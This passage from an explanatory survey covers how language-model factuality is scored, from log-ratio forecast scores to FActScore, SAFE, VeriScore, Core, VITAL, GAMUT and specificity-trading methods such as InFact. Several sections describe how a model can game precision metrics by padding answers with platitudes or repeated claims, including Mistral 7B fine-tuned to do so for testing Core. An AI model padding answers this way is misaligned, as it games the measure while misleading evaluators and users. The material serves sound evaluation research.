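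A single mistake outweighs everything else in a forecaster's record if the stated probability was exactly 0 or 1. Short of that, the loss grows slowly, by about 3.3 bits for each extra nine in the stated probability. A forecaster who says 99.9% a hundred times against a prior of ½, and is wrong once, still gains about 90 bits overall. MacKay recommends never giving a probability of 0 or 1, which statisticians call Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Scots to think it possible that they were mistaken. The rule doesn't help with a flat claim that comes with no probability, which would lose infinitely many bits at its first mistake if the evaluator read it as certain.

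### The average gain as mutual information

The log ratio measures what one forecast earned. To see what a forecaster earns on average, suppose the forecaster is calibrated. When this forecaster gives class *i* a probability of *qᵢ*, that class turns out to be true in a fraction *qᵢ* of such cases. Each time, the forecast earns log₂(*qᵢ*/π*ᵢ*), so the average gain is

Σ *qᵢ* log₂(*qᵢ*/π*ᵢ*).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast from the prior, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero when the two are the same and positive otherwise, so a calibrated forecaster can't lose on average, and gains more the further its forecasts are from the prior.

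For the doctor with the test, a positive result moves the risk from 10% to 40%, and the average gain is

0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.1) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.9) ≈ 0.449 bits.

A negative result moves the probability from 10% to 2.5%, a divergence of 0.063 bits. One patient in five tests positive, so the average over everyone is 0.2 × 0.449 + 0.8 × 0.063 ≈ 0.140 bits, the figure in the table. This average is the mutual information between the forecast and the outcome, which is how much the forecast reduces uncertainty about the outcome on average. The uncertainty about a patient was 0.469 bits before the test, so the test removes about 30% of it.

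(With three or more classes, these results hold for the log ratio of the true class. Hope and Korb's average adds a matching divergence for the classes that were false, which Lad and Sanfilippo also describe, and divides the total by the number of classes.)

The score depends heavily on calibration. Suppose the doctor tells patients who test positive that their risk is 90%, when it is really 40%. The doctor would expect each forecast to gain 2.54 bits on average, but each actually loses 0.63 bits on average. Lad and Sanfilippo prove that when two forecasters disagree, each always expects to outscore the other. A large expected gain therefore shows only that a forecaster disagrees with the prior, and evaluators have to wait for the outcomes to measure the actual gain.

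Weijs, Schoups and van de Giesen (2010), in *Why hydrological predictions should be evaluated using information theory*, separate these two effects for river forecasts. If the prior is the overall frequency of the event, their result comes to

average gain = resolution − miscalibration.

Resolution is the mutual information between forecasts and outcomes, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Miscalibration is the average divergence of the observed frequencies from the stated probabilities. The doctor who says 90% has the same test and the same resolution, 0.140 bits, but loses 0.217 bits to miscalibration and scores −0.077. The lazy expert would have served patients better, at least until someone worked out that this doctor's "90%" means a 40% chance.

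Finley's tornado forecasts do better on this measure than they did when only the surprisal of correct forecasts counted, which ranked him below someone who always forecast a tornado. The mutual information in his table is about 0.032 bits per forecast, or 91 bits in total, while always forecasting "tornado" or always forecasting "no tornado" scores zero. His forecasts removed about a quarter of the uncertainty about where tornadoes would strike. To score the full 91 bits, he would have had to give the right probability of a tornado with each forecast, 28% for "tornado" and 0.85% for "no tornado", but nobody knew those figures until the season was over.

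Mutual information can also separate systems that tie under any penalty for errors. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (Hu, He and Yuan, 2011) discusses two classifiers that the physicist David MacKay made up to show how hard such comparisons are. Both are given 90 negative cases and 10 positive ones, and both are right 83 times, wrong 6 times and abstain 11 times. The first finds 9 of the 10 positives and abstains on the other. The second finds 5 and abstains on 5. Mutual information favours the first, by 0.275 bits to 0.250. The second classifier's abstentions contain 6 negatives and 5 positives, the same mixture as the cases it labels positive, so a user learns no more from "positive" than from "don't know".

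The weakness of mutual information is that it ignores what the labels mean. If Finley had swapped "tornado" and "no tornado" in every forecast, he would have been wrong 96.6% of the time and still scored 0.032 bits per forecast. Hu and colleagues warn about a milder form of this problem, in which a classifier gets more cases right but its mutual information falls. Scoring each stated probability by the log of its ratio to the prior avoids the problem, because a forecaster who swaps the labels is then penalized for miscalibration.

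## Discounting obvious claims in long answers

A log-ratio score requires a stated probability, which a language model usually doesn't give when it writes a biography. Evaluators typically score the biography by factual precision, which a model can raise by adding obvious claims. The two main fixes researchers have tried are removing claims that were obvious in advance and giving more weight to claims that matter to the question. Both give little or no credit for "Biden is a human", but they can rank other claims in opposite orders.

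### How an answer becomes a percentage

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into atomic facts, meaning short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and checked whether English Wikipedia supported each one. A system's score is the share of its facts that were supported, averaged over the people, excluding refusals. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Annotation cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also had language models split the biographies and check the facts. The best automatic versions came within two percentage points of the human scores.

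SAFE, short for Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, extended the method beyond biographies in 2024 by checking claims against Google results. It also rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, for instance by replacing "he" with a name, and discards claims that don't bear on the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that it extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number". From one passage it produced four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place" and ending with Longwood House as one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. (They ran SAFE without its relevance check to save time and money, so the full system might have dropped some of these.)

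Their own system, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state that a reliable source could confirm. It skips opinions, advice and fiction. It then searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the results support it. Human raters preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. But VeriScore's definition still admits obvious claims such as "Biden is a human", which describes a state and is very easy to verify.

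All three systems are therefore open to padding. If the evidence supports *s* of an answer's *n* claims and the model adds *m* claims that are certain to pass, precision becomes

(*s* + *m*) / (*n* + *m*),

which is higher than before unless the answer was already perfect. A biography with 12 true claims out of 20 scores 60%. With 20 platitudes added it scores 80%, although it contains the same eight errors and no new information. Repeating one true claim 20 times has the same effect if the splitting step doesn't remove the copies.

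Min and colleagues acknowledge that their score gives every fact equal weight and doesn't penalize a model for writing less. One of their examples is a high-precision biography of Mary I of England that never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Their annotators marked some facts as irrelevant, and the published percentages imply that these counted against the system. That doesn't stop a model from padding its answer with relevant but obvious claims.

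Later tests found the same weakness in other scores. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, examined six scores that measure whether a summary agrees with its source document. Appending sentences with no content to a summary raised most of the scores, often by more than switching to a more factual model did. Asking GPT-4o-mini for a rating was much more robust, though its ratings relied on the model's own knowledge when the document contradicted it. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found that VeriScore credits claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated. For methods that produce long responses, filtering out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on a second set of prompts.

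The choice of evidence and the treatment of empty responses can affect scores even more than padding does. In the same paper, checking the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web lowered precision by about 20 points for the long-response methods and changed their ranking. FActScore leaves out people the model declines to write about, while the paper's main figures give a response with no claims a precision of zero. Dropping those empty responses raised one method's precision from 10% to 78%.

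### Counting true claims up to K

A model can also get perfect precision by writing one safe sentence. SAFE's answer to this was F1@K, which VeriScore adopted. The evaluator chooses a number *K* of true claims that a full answer should contain. With *S* supported claims out of *n*,

precision = *S*/*n*,

recall = *S*/*K*, up to a maximum of 1,

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims that all the tested models made on the same kind of task, which for biographies was 26. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which still uses VeriScore as its main measure, takes the median number of supported claims instead.

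The new score deals with the one-sentence biography, but it makes padding more profitable:

| Biography | Claims | True | Precision | F1@26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 100% | 7% |
| A serious attempt | 20 | 12 | 60% | 52% |
| The same attempt plus 14 platitudes | 34 | 26 | 76% | 87% |
| 26 platitudes | 26 | 26 | 100% | 100% |

Adding 14 platitudes to the serious attempt raises its precision by 16 points and its F1@26 by 35. The reason is that, as long as *S* is no greater than *K*, the formula simplifies to

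F1@K = 2*S* / (*n* + *K*).

Each platitude adds 2 to the score's numerator and 1 to its denominator, whereas in plain precision it adds 1 to each. Once an answer has *K* true claims, more platitudes still raise precision but no longer raise recall.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K favours longer outputs. In their results, two versions of GPT-3.5 averaged about 9 and 16 sentences per response and scored 43.5 and 56.0. They attribute the gap to the shorter responses' lower recall. They also point out that a model with short, direct answers loses points when other models add auxiliary information, because the additions raise *K*. If other developers padded their models' answers, a concise model's score would fall even if its own answers stayed the same.

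### Core's filter

Core, which Jiang and colleagues published in the Findings of the ACL conference in 2025, fits between the splitting and checking steps of any of these systems. It works as follows:

1. The evaluator lists claims that hold for almost anything in the domain, which Jiang and colleagues call "bleached" claims. Their list for biographies has nine, including "[name] is a person", "[name] breathes", "somebody knows [name]" and, more questionably, "[name] is a star".
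2. A language-inference model estimates the probability of each claim in the answer, given that list. The claim's weight is −log P(claim | list), its surprisal for somebody who knows only the platitudes.
3. A second model looks for claims that a platitude already implies, and Core gives these a weight of zero. It then subtracts a small constant from every weight, so claims with almost no surprisal end up below zero.
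4. An optimizer selects the set of claims with the greatest total weight in which no claim implies another.
5. The original system checks the selected claims and reports the share that the evidence supports.

The model in step 2 reads a premise and a hypothesis and estimates how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Such models work best with short premises, so Jiang and colleagues give it one platitude at a time and keep the lowest surprisal. If "Adil Rami plays football" had a probability of 2% given that he is a person and 10% given that he is a star, its weight would be log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. (The formula for step 3 in their appendix is the wrong way round. As printed, it would discard every claim that the platitudes do *not* imply.)

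Step 4 removes repeated claims. "Adil Rami plays football" and "Adil Rami's sport is football" imply each other, so only one can stay. "Adil Rami plays as a central defender" implies both and is less probable, so it replaces them. A claim that he joined AC Milan could stay too, since it neither implies nor follows from his position. The optimizer must also keep a minimum share of claims that follow from the model's original sentences, because the splitting step sometimes adds claims that don't.

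The weights also keep a model from getting credit by naming every option when it can't identify the right one. Suppose an answer states that a coin landed both heads and tails, and the splitting step produces the claims "heads", "tails" and "heads and tails". With equal weights, the optimizer would select the two separate claims, one of which is true, for a score of 50%. With surprisal weights, it selects the combined claim, which is impossible, so the score is zero.

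### Why the weights don't pay for surprise

The pseudocode in Core's appendix returns a list of claims without their weights. Surprisal therefore determines which claims the evaluator checks, but each selected claim counts the same, however many bits of information it carries. Core filters the claims first, then measures ordinary factual precision on those that remain.

Suppose Core keeps ten claims from each of two answers. In the first answer, nine true claims have a prior of 0.8 and one false claim has a prior of 0.001. In the second, nine true claims have a prior of 0.001 and the false one has a prior of 0.8. Core gives both answers 90%. *MAD-Fact* (2025) weights claims by importance and divides the weight of the true claims by the weight of all the claims. The same formula with surprisal as the weight would give the first answer 23% and the second 99.6%.

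It also means that padding can still work with slightly less obvious claims. "He went to school", "he has travelled abroad" and "he has appeared in a newspaper" are safe for nearly every footballer, but none follows from the nine platitudes or from the others. If 12 of an answer's 20 surviving claims are true, adding 20 true claims of this kind would raise the share from 60% to 80%, as platitudes did before. Jiang and colleagues note that without the small deduction in step 3, any claim that didn't conflict with another would survive, however uninformative. A larger deduction would exclude more easy claims, but someone would have to choose the cut-off, and the estimated probabilities would have to be accurate enough to support it.

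### Tests with padded text

To test Core, Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Mistral 7B to write two kinds of bad text. Uninformative biographies contain sentences like "Adil Rami has certain abilities". Repetitive ones restate a single fact, such as his profession, around twenty times. The table compares their scores with those of the model's normal output:

| Topic and scoring system | | Normal | Uninformative | Repetitive |
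|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | without Core | 54.0% | 83.0% | 78.0% |
| | with Core | 49.6% | 36.2% | 21.9% |
| Biographies, SAFE | without Core | 61.7% | 84.8% | 80.6% |
| | with Core | 61.3% | 29.6% | 14.5% |
| Geography, FActScore | without Core | 79.9% | 86.7% | 84.9% |
| | with Core | 78.3% | 53.7% | 32.7% |
| Medicine, SAFE | without Core | 83.4% | 83.6% | 87.3% |
| | with Core | 71.3% | 4.2% | 1.8% |

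The bad text scores higher than the normal text in every row without Core, and lower in every row with it. Core lowers the scores of normal biographies by only a few points. GPT-2, a much weaker model, scored 82.2% with uninformative biographies before Core filtered them and 0.68% after. Its repetitive biographies scored only 35.4% even without Core, probably because a model has to generate one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

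The medical results are less clear. Before filtering, padding barely raised scores because normal answers already scored 83.4%. The filter lowered the score of those normal answers by 12 points. It may have rightly removed many safe generalities, or it may have removed basic medical facts that a patient would want to hear. The averages can't distinguish between these explanations.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took the supported claims from normal biographies, had GPT-3.5 make about half of them false, and merged the results into new summaries. They then appended uninformative or repetitive sentences. With fewer than ten such sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the clean ones on plain FActScore, but they never did with Core.

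These experiments show that Core stops the padding it was designed to stop, but they provide less evidence about other kinds. The hand-written examples behind the uninformative biographies include "is capable of breathing" and "has certain abilities", which closely match entries on the list of platitudes. Nobody trained a model to look for easy claims that get past the filter. Jiang and colleagues tested how the scores behaved instead of comparing them with human judgements of the same biographies, because they considered such judgements hard to collect reliably. They warn that Core can't guard against every manipulation and that it depends on the quality of its inference models. Changing the model that detects implications made little difference (the resulting scores had correlations of at least 0.98), but that comparison didn't cover the model that estimates the probabilities.

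### Weighting by importance

Core cannot detect when an answer leaves out the main point. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking how many planets the solar system has. A long answer that lists the planets correctly but puts the total at nine has only one false claim among many true ones, so it still gets high precision.

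Their measures, called VITAL, use a language model to label each claim as vital, okay or less important for answering the question, regardless of whether it is true. VITAL precision is the share of vital claims that the evidence supports. VITAL recall starts from a list of vital facts drawn from reference documents and measures how many of them the answer contains. To test the measures, Wanner and colleagues collected answers to 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o remove or falsify the most important fact in each. In an answer about which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, it changed "Apache" to "Sioux". For questions with a single answer, the averages were:

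| | Original answer | Key fact removed | Key fact falsified |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| VITAL precision | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| VITAL recall | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

FActScore rose slightly when the key fact was removed. VITAL precision fell much more than FActScore when the key fact was false, but only recall could detect a missing one. GPT-4o both chose which fact to falsify or remove and labelled the claims by importance, so the good results may partly reflect consistency between its own judgments. Another measure, which flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support, caught 90% of the falsified answers but also flagged 45% of the originals.

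For open-ended requests, the improvement over FActScore was small. A falsified key fact lowered VITAL precision by 7 points and FActScore by 5. Wanner and colleagues point out that it isn't clear whether a person's occupation, achievements or birthplace matters most in a biography. Their model labelled about 11 claims per open-ended answer as vital, compared with 4 for single-answer questions. They also leave open how much more a vital claim should count than a minor one. VITAL precision doesn't remove repeats either, so an answer that restated one correct vital claim ten times could still score well despite a wrong one.

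Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, give each fact a numerical weight. They retrieve documents about the question, extract a list of reference facts, and have a language model rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and from 1 to 5 for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. With equal emphasis on the two ratings, the weight is

(relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4,

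which runs from 0 to 2. Weighted recall is the total weight of the facts the answer covers, divided by the total weight of all the reference facts. Padding earns nothing unless it happens to match a reference fact.

Jafari and colleagues found that models covered a few of the most important facts more reliably than the full set. They also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall, but their results are more mixed. On LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics, three of the six models had higher recall than precision, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with 44.4% recall and 28.6% precision. No model's recall on biographies exceeded 10.9%, although the small sets of retrieved documents may have made both precision and recall understate the quality of the biographies.

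These methods also involve judgements about obviousness. Wanner and colleagues' model labelled "X is a song" as less important in an answer about a song, and Core would probably have dropped it too. Jafari and colleagues' instructions for extracting reference facts include "Avoid general statements that apply to many things", which removes many platitudes before their importance is rated.

### When surprise and importance disagree

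The two kinds of weight come apart when the most useful thing to say is also the most predictable. Suppose someone asks what it might mean that their father has crushing chest pain spreading down his left arm. An answer includes two true claims:

| Claim | Prior | Surprisal | Relevance and salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "These can be signs of a heart attack." | 0.97 | 0.04 bits | 5 and 5 | 2 |
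| "René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816." | 0.01 | 6.64 bits | 1 and 1 | 0 |

The priors are rough guesses at the probability that an adult who has read the question would give each claim, and the ratings follow Jafari and colleagues' scale. The stethoscope claim has about 150 times the surprisal of the warning, but the warning gets the maximum importance weight and the stethoscope claim gets none.

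Core can also use a relevance check, which multiplies a claim's weight by 1 or 0. This would remove the stethoscope claim but wouldn't raise the value of the warning. A lower prior could do that, such as the prior of someone who had never heard of these symptoms.

Errors and omissions affect the scores differently. If the answer left out the warning but kept the stethoscope claim, it would score 100% under Core without the relevance check. Its importance-weighted recall would be zero if the warning was the only reference fact with any weight. If the answer instead denied that these were signs of a heart attack, it would score 50% under Core, because one of its two claims would be true. Weighting claims by surprisal wouldn't help much. The denial has a prior of 0.03 and so a weight of 5.06 bits, which would give the answer a score of 6.64/(6.64 + 5.06), or 57%. Its importance-weighted precision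 would be zero.

Weighting claims by importance therefore works better when the user asks a specific question, because the question makes clear what the answer must contain. For an open-ended request like "tell me about Adil Rami", people can reasonably disagree about which facts are vital, so filtering out platitudes is easier to defend.

GAMUT, a test from Meta, also uses importance weights, but people decide much of what is important before any model answers. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, built it from 1,813 questions about photographs, most taken with smart glasses. In one, a user looking at a plate of jollof rice asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. A language model drafted a checklist for each question, and human annotators revised it. The checklists average 15 items. "Answer-critical"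 items make up 60% of the score, "valuable" ones 30% and "context" 10%. Chen and colleagues chose these weights so that an answer covering only the critical items would get roughly a passing score.

A checklist can also handle questions with many good answers. If someone asks for dishes that use a certain ingredient, one item might require any two from a list of seven. Naming more of the seven earns extra credit, which is weighted as less important, and naming a dish outside the list earns nothing.

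GAMUT distinguishes an omission from a contradiction. Within each level of importance, the score is

(met + ½ × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted).

An answer that meets five of six critical items and omits the sixth gets 5/6, or 83%, for that level. If it contradicts the sixth, it gets 3/7, or 43%.

When Chen and colleagues tested 14 models in August 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 58.7%. It omitted 29% of the checklist items and contradicted only 4%, while the weakest model omitted 68%. Measuring only precision would miss most of these failures. Gemini 3.1 Pro also drafted the checklists and served as the main judge. The ranking was the same with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, so bias in the judging is unlikely, but Gemini may still have benefited from drafting the checklists.

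Chen and colleagues also made a text-only version in which the question names the subject. They removed the critical item for identifying the subject, since a model could meet it by repeating the question. This is the same reasoning as Core's, applied to a single claim. A claim already stated in the question has a prior close to 1, so it deserves no credit.

With the checklist, padding doesn't raise an answer's score because claims that match no item are ignored. Invented details can go unpenalized for the same reason. A model that correctly described jollof rice and then made up a story about the chef who created it would lose no points unless the story contradicted an item on the list. To catch such inventions, an evaluator still has to extract the answer's claims and check them.

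## Choosing between a vague safe answer and a precise risky one

Filters and weights take each claim as the model wrote it, but the model also chooses how detailed to be, and it can make almost any claim safer by making it vaguer. If someone asks where Barack Obama was born, "Honolulu", "Hawaii", "the United States" and "Earth" are all true. Each answer entails the vaguer ones, so it can't be more probable than they are. A model that is unsure of the fact might give the four answers probabilities of 80%, 92%, 98% and 100%. If only correctness counted, it should say "Earth", which is no more useful than abstaining.

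Long before language models, philosophers developed one response to this problem by treating truth and information as separate aims. Someone answering a question then has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

### Two measures of content

In a 1952 technical report, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed two ways to measure how much a statement says. Both start from its probability *p* before any evidence comes in. The first measure is 1 − *p*, the share of the possibilities that the statement rules out. The second is −log₂ *p*, its surprisal. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wanted *p* to come from the logic of a language, but population shares are an easier stand-in. Suppose 1 person in 25 was born in the United States, 1 in 5,000 in Hawaii and 1 in 8,000 in Honolulu:

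| Answer | 1 − *p* | −log₂ *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 0 | 0 bits |
| The United States | 0.96 | 4.6 bits |
| Hawaii | 0.9998 | 12.3 bits |
| Honolulu | 0.9999 | 13.0 bits |

The two measures always rank answers in the same order but space them very differently. The first gives "the United States" 96% of the maximum possible content, so naming the city adds little. The second scores "Honolulu" almost three times as high as "the United States".

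The more a theory says, the less probable it is, so scientists who wanted the most probable theories would say as little as possible. Karl Popper thought they should instead aim for theories that rule out a great deal and then try hard to refute them. A bold theory gains its standing by surviving those attempts. This approach is more useful to a physicist who can run the experiment than to someone who asks a chatbot for a birthplace and plans to use the answer without checking it.

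### Levi's rule for a cautious and a bold inquirer

In his 1967 book *Gambling with Truth*, the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a rule for deciding what to accept on the available evidence, which he restated in *Degrees of Belief* (Levi, 2005). He argued that inquirers need to aim both to avoid error and to gain information. Those who only want to avoid error will never accept anything they don't already know, and those who only want information should contradict themselves, because a contradiction rules out every possibility.

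The rule starts from a list of possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Each possibility has a probability *Q*, which is how likely the inquirer thinks it is, and a share *M* of the informational value, which is how much it would be worth to rule it out. The shares add up to 1. The inquirer also has a degree of boldness *q* between 0 and 1, and rules out a possibility when

*Q* < *q* × *M*.

The answer is whatever remains. With four equal shares, the birthplace question looks like this:

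| Possibility | *Q* | *M* | Ruled out if *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 0.80 | 0.25 | never |
| Elsewhere in Hawaii | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Elsewhere in the United States | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Outside the United States | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

A cautious inquirer with a boldness of *q* = 0.2 rules out anything less likely than 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. That removes only a birth abroad, so the answer is "the United States". A bold inquirer with *q* = 0.6 has a cut-off of 0.15, which leaves only Honolulu. At *q* = 0.4 the answer is "Hawaii", and below 0.08 it is only "Earth".

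The rule follows from giving an answer *A* a weight of α for being true and 1 − α for its content, 1 − *M*(*A*). The expected value is

α*Q*(*A*) + (1 − α)(1 − *M*(*A*)).

Dividing by α and dropping a constant leaves *Q*(*A*) − *qM*(*A*), where *q* = (1 − α)/α is the inquirer's boldness. This is a sum over the possibilities that the answer leaves open, so leaving one open lowers the score exactly when its own *Q* is less than its *qM*. The cautious inquirer prefers "the United States" (0.83) to "Honolulu" (0.75), while the bold one prefers "Honolulu" (0.65) to "the United States" (0.53). Boldness cannot exceed 1 because Levi required that no false answer, however informative, be worth more than a true one.

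Levi used the first of Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measures, but he insisted that *M* generally differs from the inquirer's own probabilities. If they were the same, *Q* could never fall below *qQ*, and even the boldest inquirer would have to answer "Earth". Log-ratio scores for forecasts likewise need the forecaster's probability to be separate from the prior.

*M* can also express importance, because it reflects what the inquirer wants to know. A lawyer who only needs to know whether someone was born in the United States might give 97% of the informational value to ruling out a birth abroad and 1% to each of the other possibilities. The rule then selects "the United States" at any boldness above about 0.02, and never a more specific answer.

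Equal shares depend on how the list of possibilities is divided, so they are less neutral than they look. Suppose separate entries for the other 49 states and Washington, DC, replace "elsewhere in the United States". Each of the 53 possibilities now has a share of about 0.019, and each of the 50 new entries has a probability of about 0.001. Both the cautious and the bold inquirer rule out all 50 but keep the birth abroad, because its 2% probability is still in a single entry. Both conclude "in Hawaii or abroad", an answer nobody would give. An evaluator who uses Levi's rule therefore has to choose the shares as well as the degree of boldness.

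Olsson (2006), in *Potential Answers*, objects that a coarse answer may not answer the question at all. If a chemist wants to know whether a liquid will turn red, white or blue, the evidence may support nothing more precise than "red or white", but the chemist will keep investigating. Someone who asked for Obama's city of birth would also keep looking after being told "the United States". A model with a search tool may have good reason to look up the precise answer when it would otherwise give a vague one.

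### Near misses and wide ranges

Levi's rule is about how people should trade truth against information. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, studied how people actually do it, using three experiments where participants ranked estimates by preference. An earlier report, *Judgement, Graininess and Categories* (Yaniv and Foster, 1990), describes one such design. Participants imagined being a senator who asks two aides for quick estimates and later learns the truth. One aide estimated federal spending on education at $20–40 billion and the other at $18–20 billion. The true figure was $22.5 billion. Participants then chose which aide they would rather consult in future.

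*Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* (Yaniv and Foster, 1997) describes the best-known result, which comes from the third of the 1995 experiments. Participants saw two estimates of the number of countries in the United Nations in 1987, "140–150" and "50–300", and learned that the answer was 159. Ninety percent preferred "140–150", although only "50–300" contained the answer.

Yaniv and Foster explain this with a model that adds two penalties. The first is the distance from the middle of the range to the truth, divided by the width of the range. The second grows with the width. The first penalty is 14/10 = 1.4 for the narrow range and 16/250 = 0.06 for the wide one. If the second penalty is a weight *w* times the natural logarithm of the width, the narrow range has the lower total penalty whenever *w* is above about 0.4.

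In the UN example, though, the middle of the narrow range is 14 countries from the truth and the middle of the wide one is 16, so someone who ignored width and picked the closer midpoint would also choose "140–150". The education example has the same problem, with midpoints $3.5 billion and $7.5 billion away. Neither example alone can show how much people value precision itself. Both do show that people give credit for near misses, which right-or-wrong grading doesn't. If someone was born in Pearl City, a few miles from Honolulu, a right-or-wrong grader would mark "Honolulu" just as wrong as "Paris".

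The preference for narrow ranges may not hold everywhere. *Boundary effect* (2018), a paper on how people judge forecasts, suggests that a wide range may look better in hindsight because it covers more outcomes.

People also produce ranges that are too narrow. In the 1997 study, 43 people gave ranges for 42 quantities, such as the height of Mount Everest, and were supposed to be 95% sure of each. Only 43% of the ranges contained the truth, and the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times wider to reach 95%. Other participants, who answered as if a friend had asked in casual conversation, gave ranges of about the same width.

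When people give precise answers that are often wrong, psychologists usually call it overconfidence. *The Case for Overconfidence is Overstated*, an essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern, argues that people are instead trading accuracy for information, as they do in ordinary conversation. It cites an experiment in which people gave ten ranges, each supposed to be 90% certain to contain the right answer, then estimated that only about six did. They seem to have known that their ranges were too narrow. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) similarly found that people who knew little about a question often gave answers too precise for their own standard of confidence, even though they were free to be vaguer. When "don't know" was an option, they could use it to avoid choosing between an answer they weren't confident in and one too vague to be useful.

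People vary a lot in how much risk they accept for a more precise answer. The Experimental Philosophy Blog (2025) describes an experiment in which people guessed the colour of a ball from a box. When the box held nine balls of one colour and one each of three others, most people named a single colour. With six, three, two and one, about half named one colour and half named two. Those who named one in the second case were bolder than Levi's rule with equal shares allows, because the runner-up had a probability of 25% and the cut-off for ruling out a colour can't go above that. This doesn't refute the rule, since a guess commits people to less than a belief does, but it suggests that people trade risk of error for informativeness at different rates for different purposes.

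### Teaching language models to pick a level of detail

Most short-answer tests have one reference answer, so a model that says "Hawaii" when the reference is "Honolulu" may get no credit. GRANOLA QA (Yona and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each question several correct answers, ordered from most to least detailed. It measures separately whether an answer matches any of them and how informative the match is. Core, by contrast, keeps only the most specific of several nested claims and gives no credit for the right state if the city is wrong. Yona and colleagues found that models tended to be too specific. To correct this, they sampled several answers from a model and combined them into one at the level of detail where they agreed. If the samples were "Honolulu", "Hilo" and "Kailua", for example, the combined answer would be "Hawaii".

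Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, turned such series of answers into a training reward. A correct answer at level *j* earns 1/√*j*, where level 1 is the most informative. An abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. If the levels were the four answers to the birthplace question, the model with the hazy record would expect:

| Answer | Reward if right | Probability | Expected reward |
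|---|---|---|---|
| Honolulu | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Hawaii | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| The United States | 0.58 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Earth | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

It should say "Honolulu", but if its confidence in the city fell below about 79%, "Hawaii" would pay better.

The last row shows a flaw in how this scheme handles base rates. "Earth" gets half the maximum reward despite giving no information, because the reward depends on an answer's place in the list and not on how much it narrows the possibilities. Adding or removing a level changes the reward for every answer below it. Whoever writes the list has to leave out the obvious answers, which again requires a judgement about priors.

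Cohen and colleagues trained in two stages, on 3,000 questions. In the first stage, if the model gave a correct answer, they trained it on an answer one level more informative. If it gave a wrong one, they trained it to say that it didn't know. In the second stage they trained it to prefer answers with a higher reward. The results for the model Llama-3.1-8B on GRANOLA QA were:

| | Accuracy | Informativeness |
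|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.1 | 53.4 |
| Trained only to copy the most informative answers | 71.5 | 58.0 |
| Both stages of InFact | 74.8 | 64.2 |

Copying the most informative answers produced most of the gain in accuracy, and InFact's own method produced more of the gain in informativeness. Leaving out either stage cut accuracy to about 65.

On the trivia test TriviaQA, the share of attempted questions that the same model got right rose from 53.5% to 70.1%. But the model now declined about a third of the questions, so its correct answers fell from 53.5% to 47.2% of all questions, while its wrong answers fell from 46.5% to about 20%. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, though Cohen and colleagues conclude that accuracy and informativeness can improve together without one.

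The training may also have taught the model to treat longer answers as more informative. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 of the trained models' mistakes. In 84% of them, the original model had also been wrong. In another 13%, the trained model's answer was much longer than the original model's.

### Backing off one claim at a time

Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, apply the same idea to long answers without retraining the model. Their example is a 2023 demonstration in which Google's chatbot Bard produced the false claim that the James Webb Space Telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The sentence would have been true, and still worth reading, without the claim to be first.

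Their method, Selective Abstraction, has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer and splits it into small claims.
2. It states its confidence in each claim. For any claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of vaguer versions and states its confidence in those too.
3. The method keeps the most specific version above the threshold, or drops the claim if there isn't one.
4. The model combines the surviving versions into a new answer.

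With a threshold of 75%, the hazy model would say "Honolulu". At 90% it would say "Hawaii", and at 95% "the United States".

To measure how much information survives, Goren and colleagues count entries in the public database Wikidata. It lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. The information in a claim is

1 − log(number of people who fit the claim) / log(number of people),

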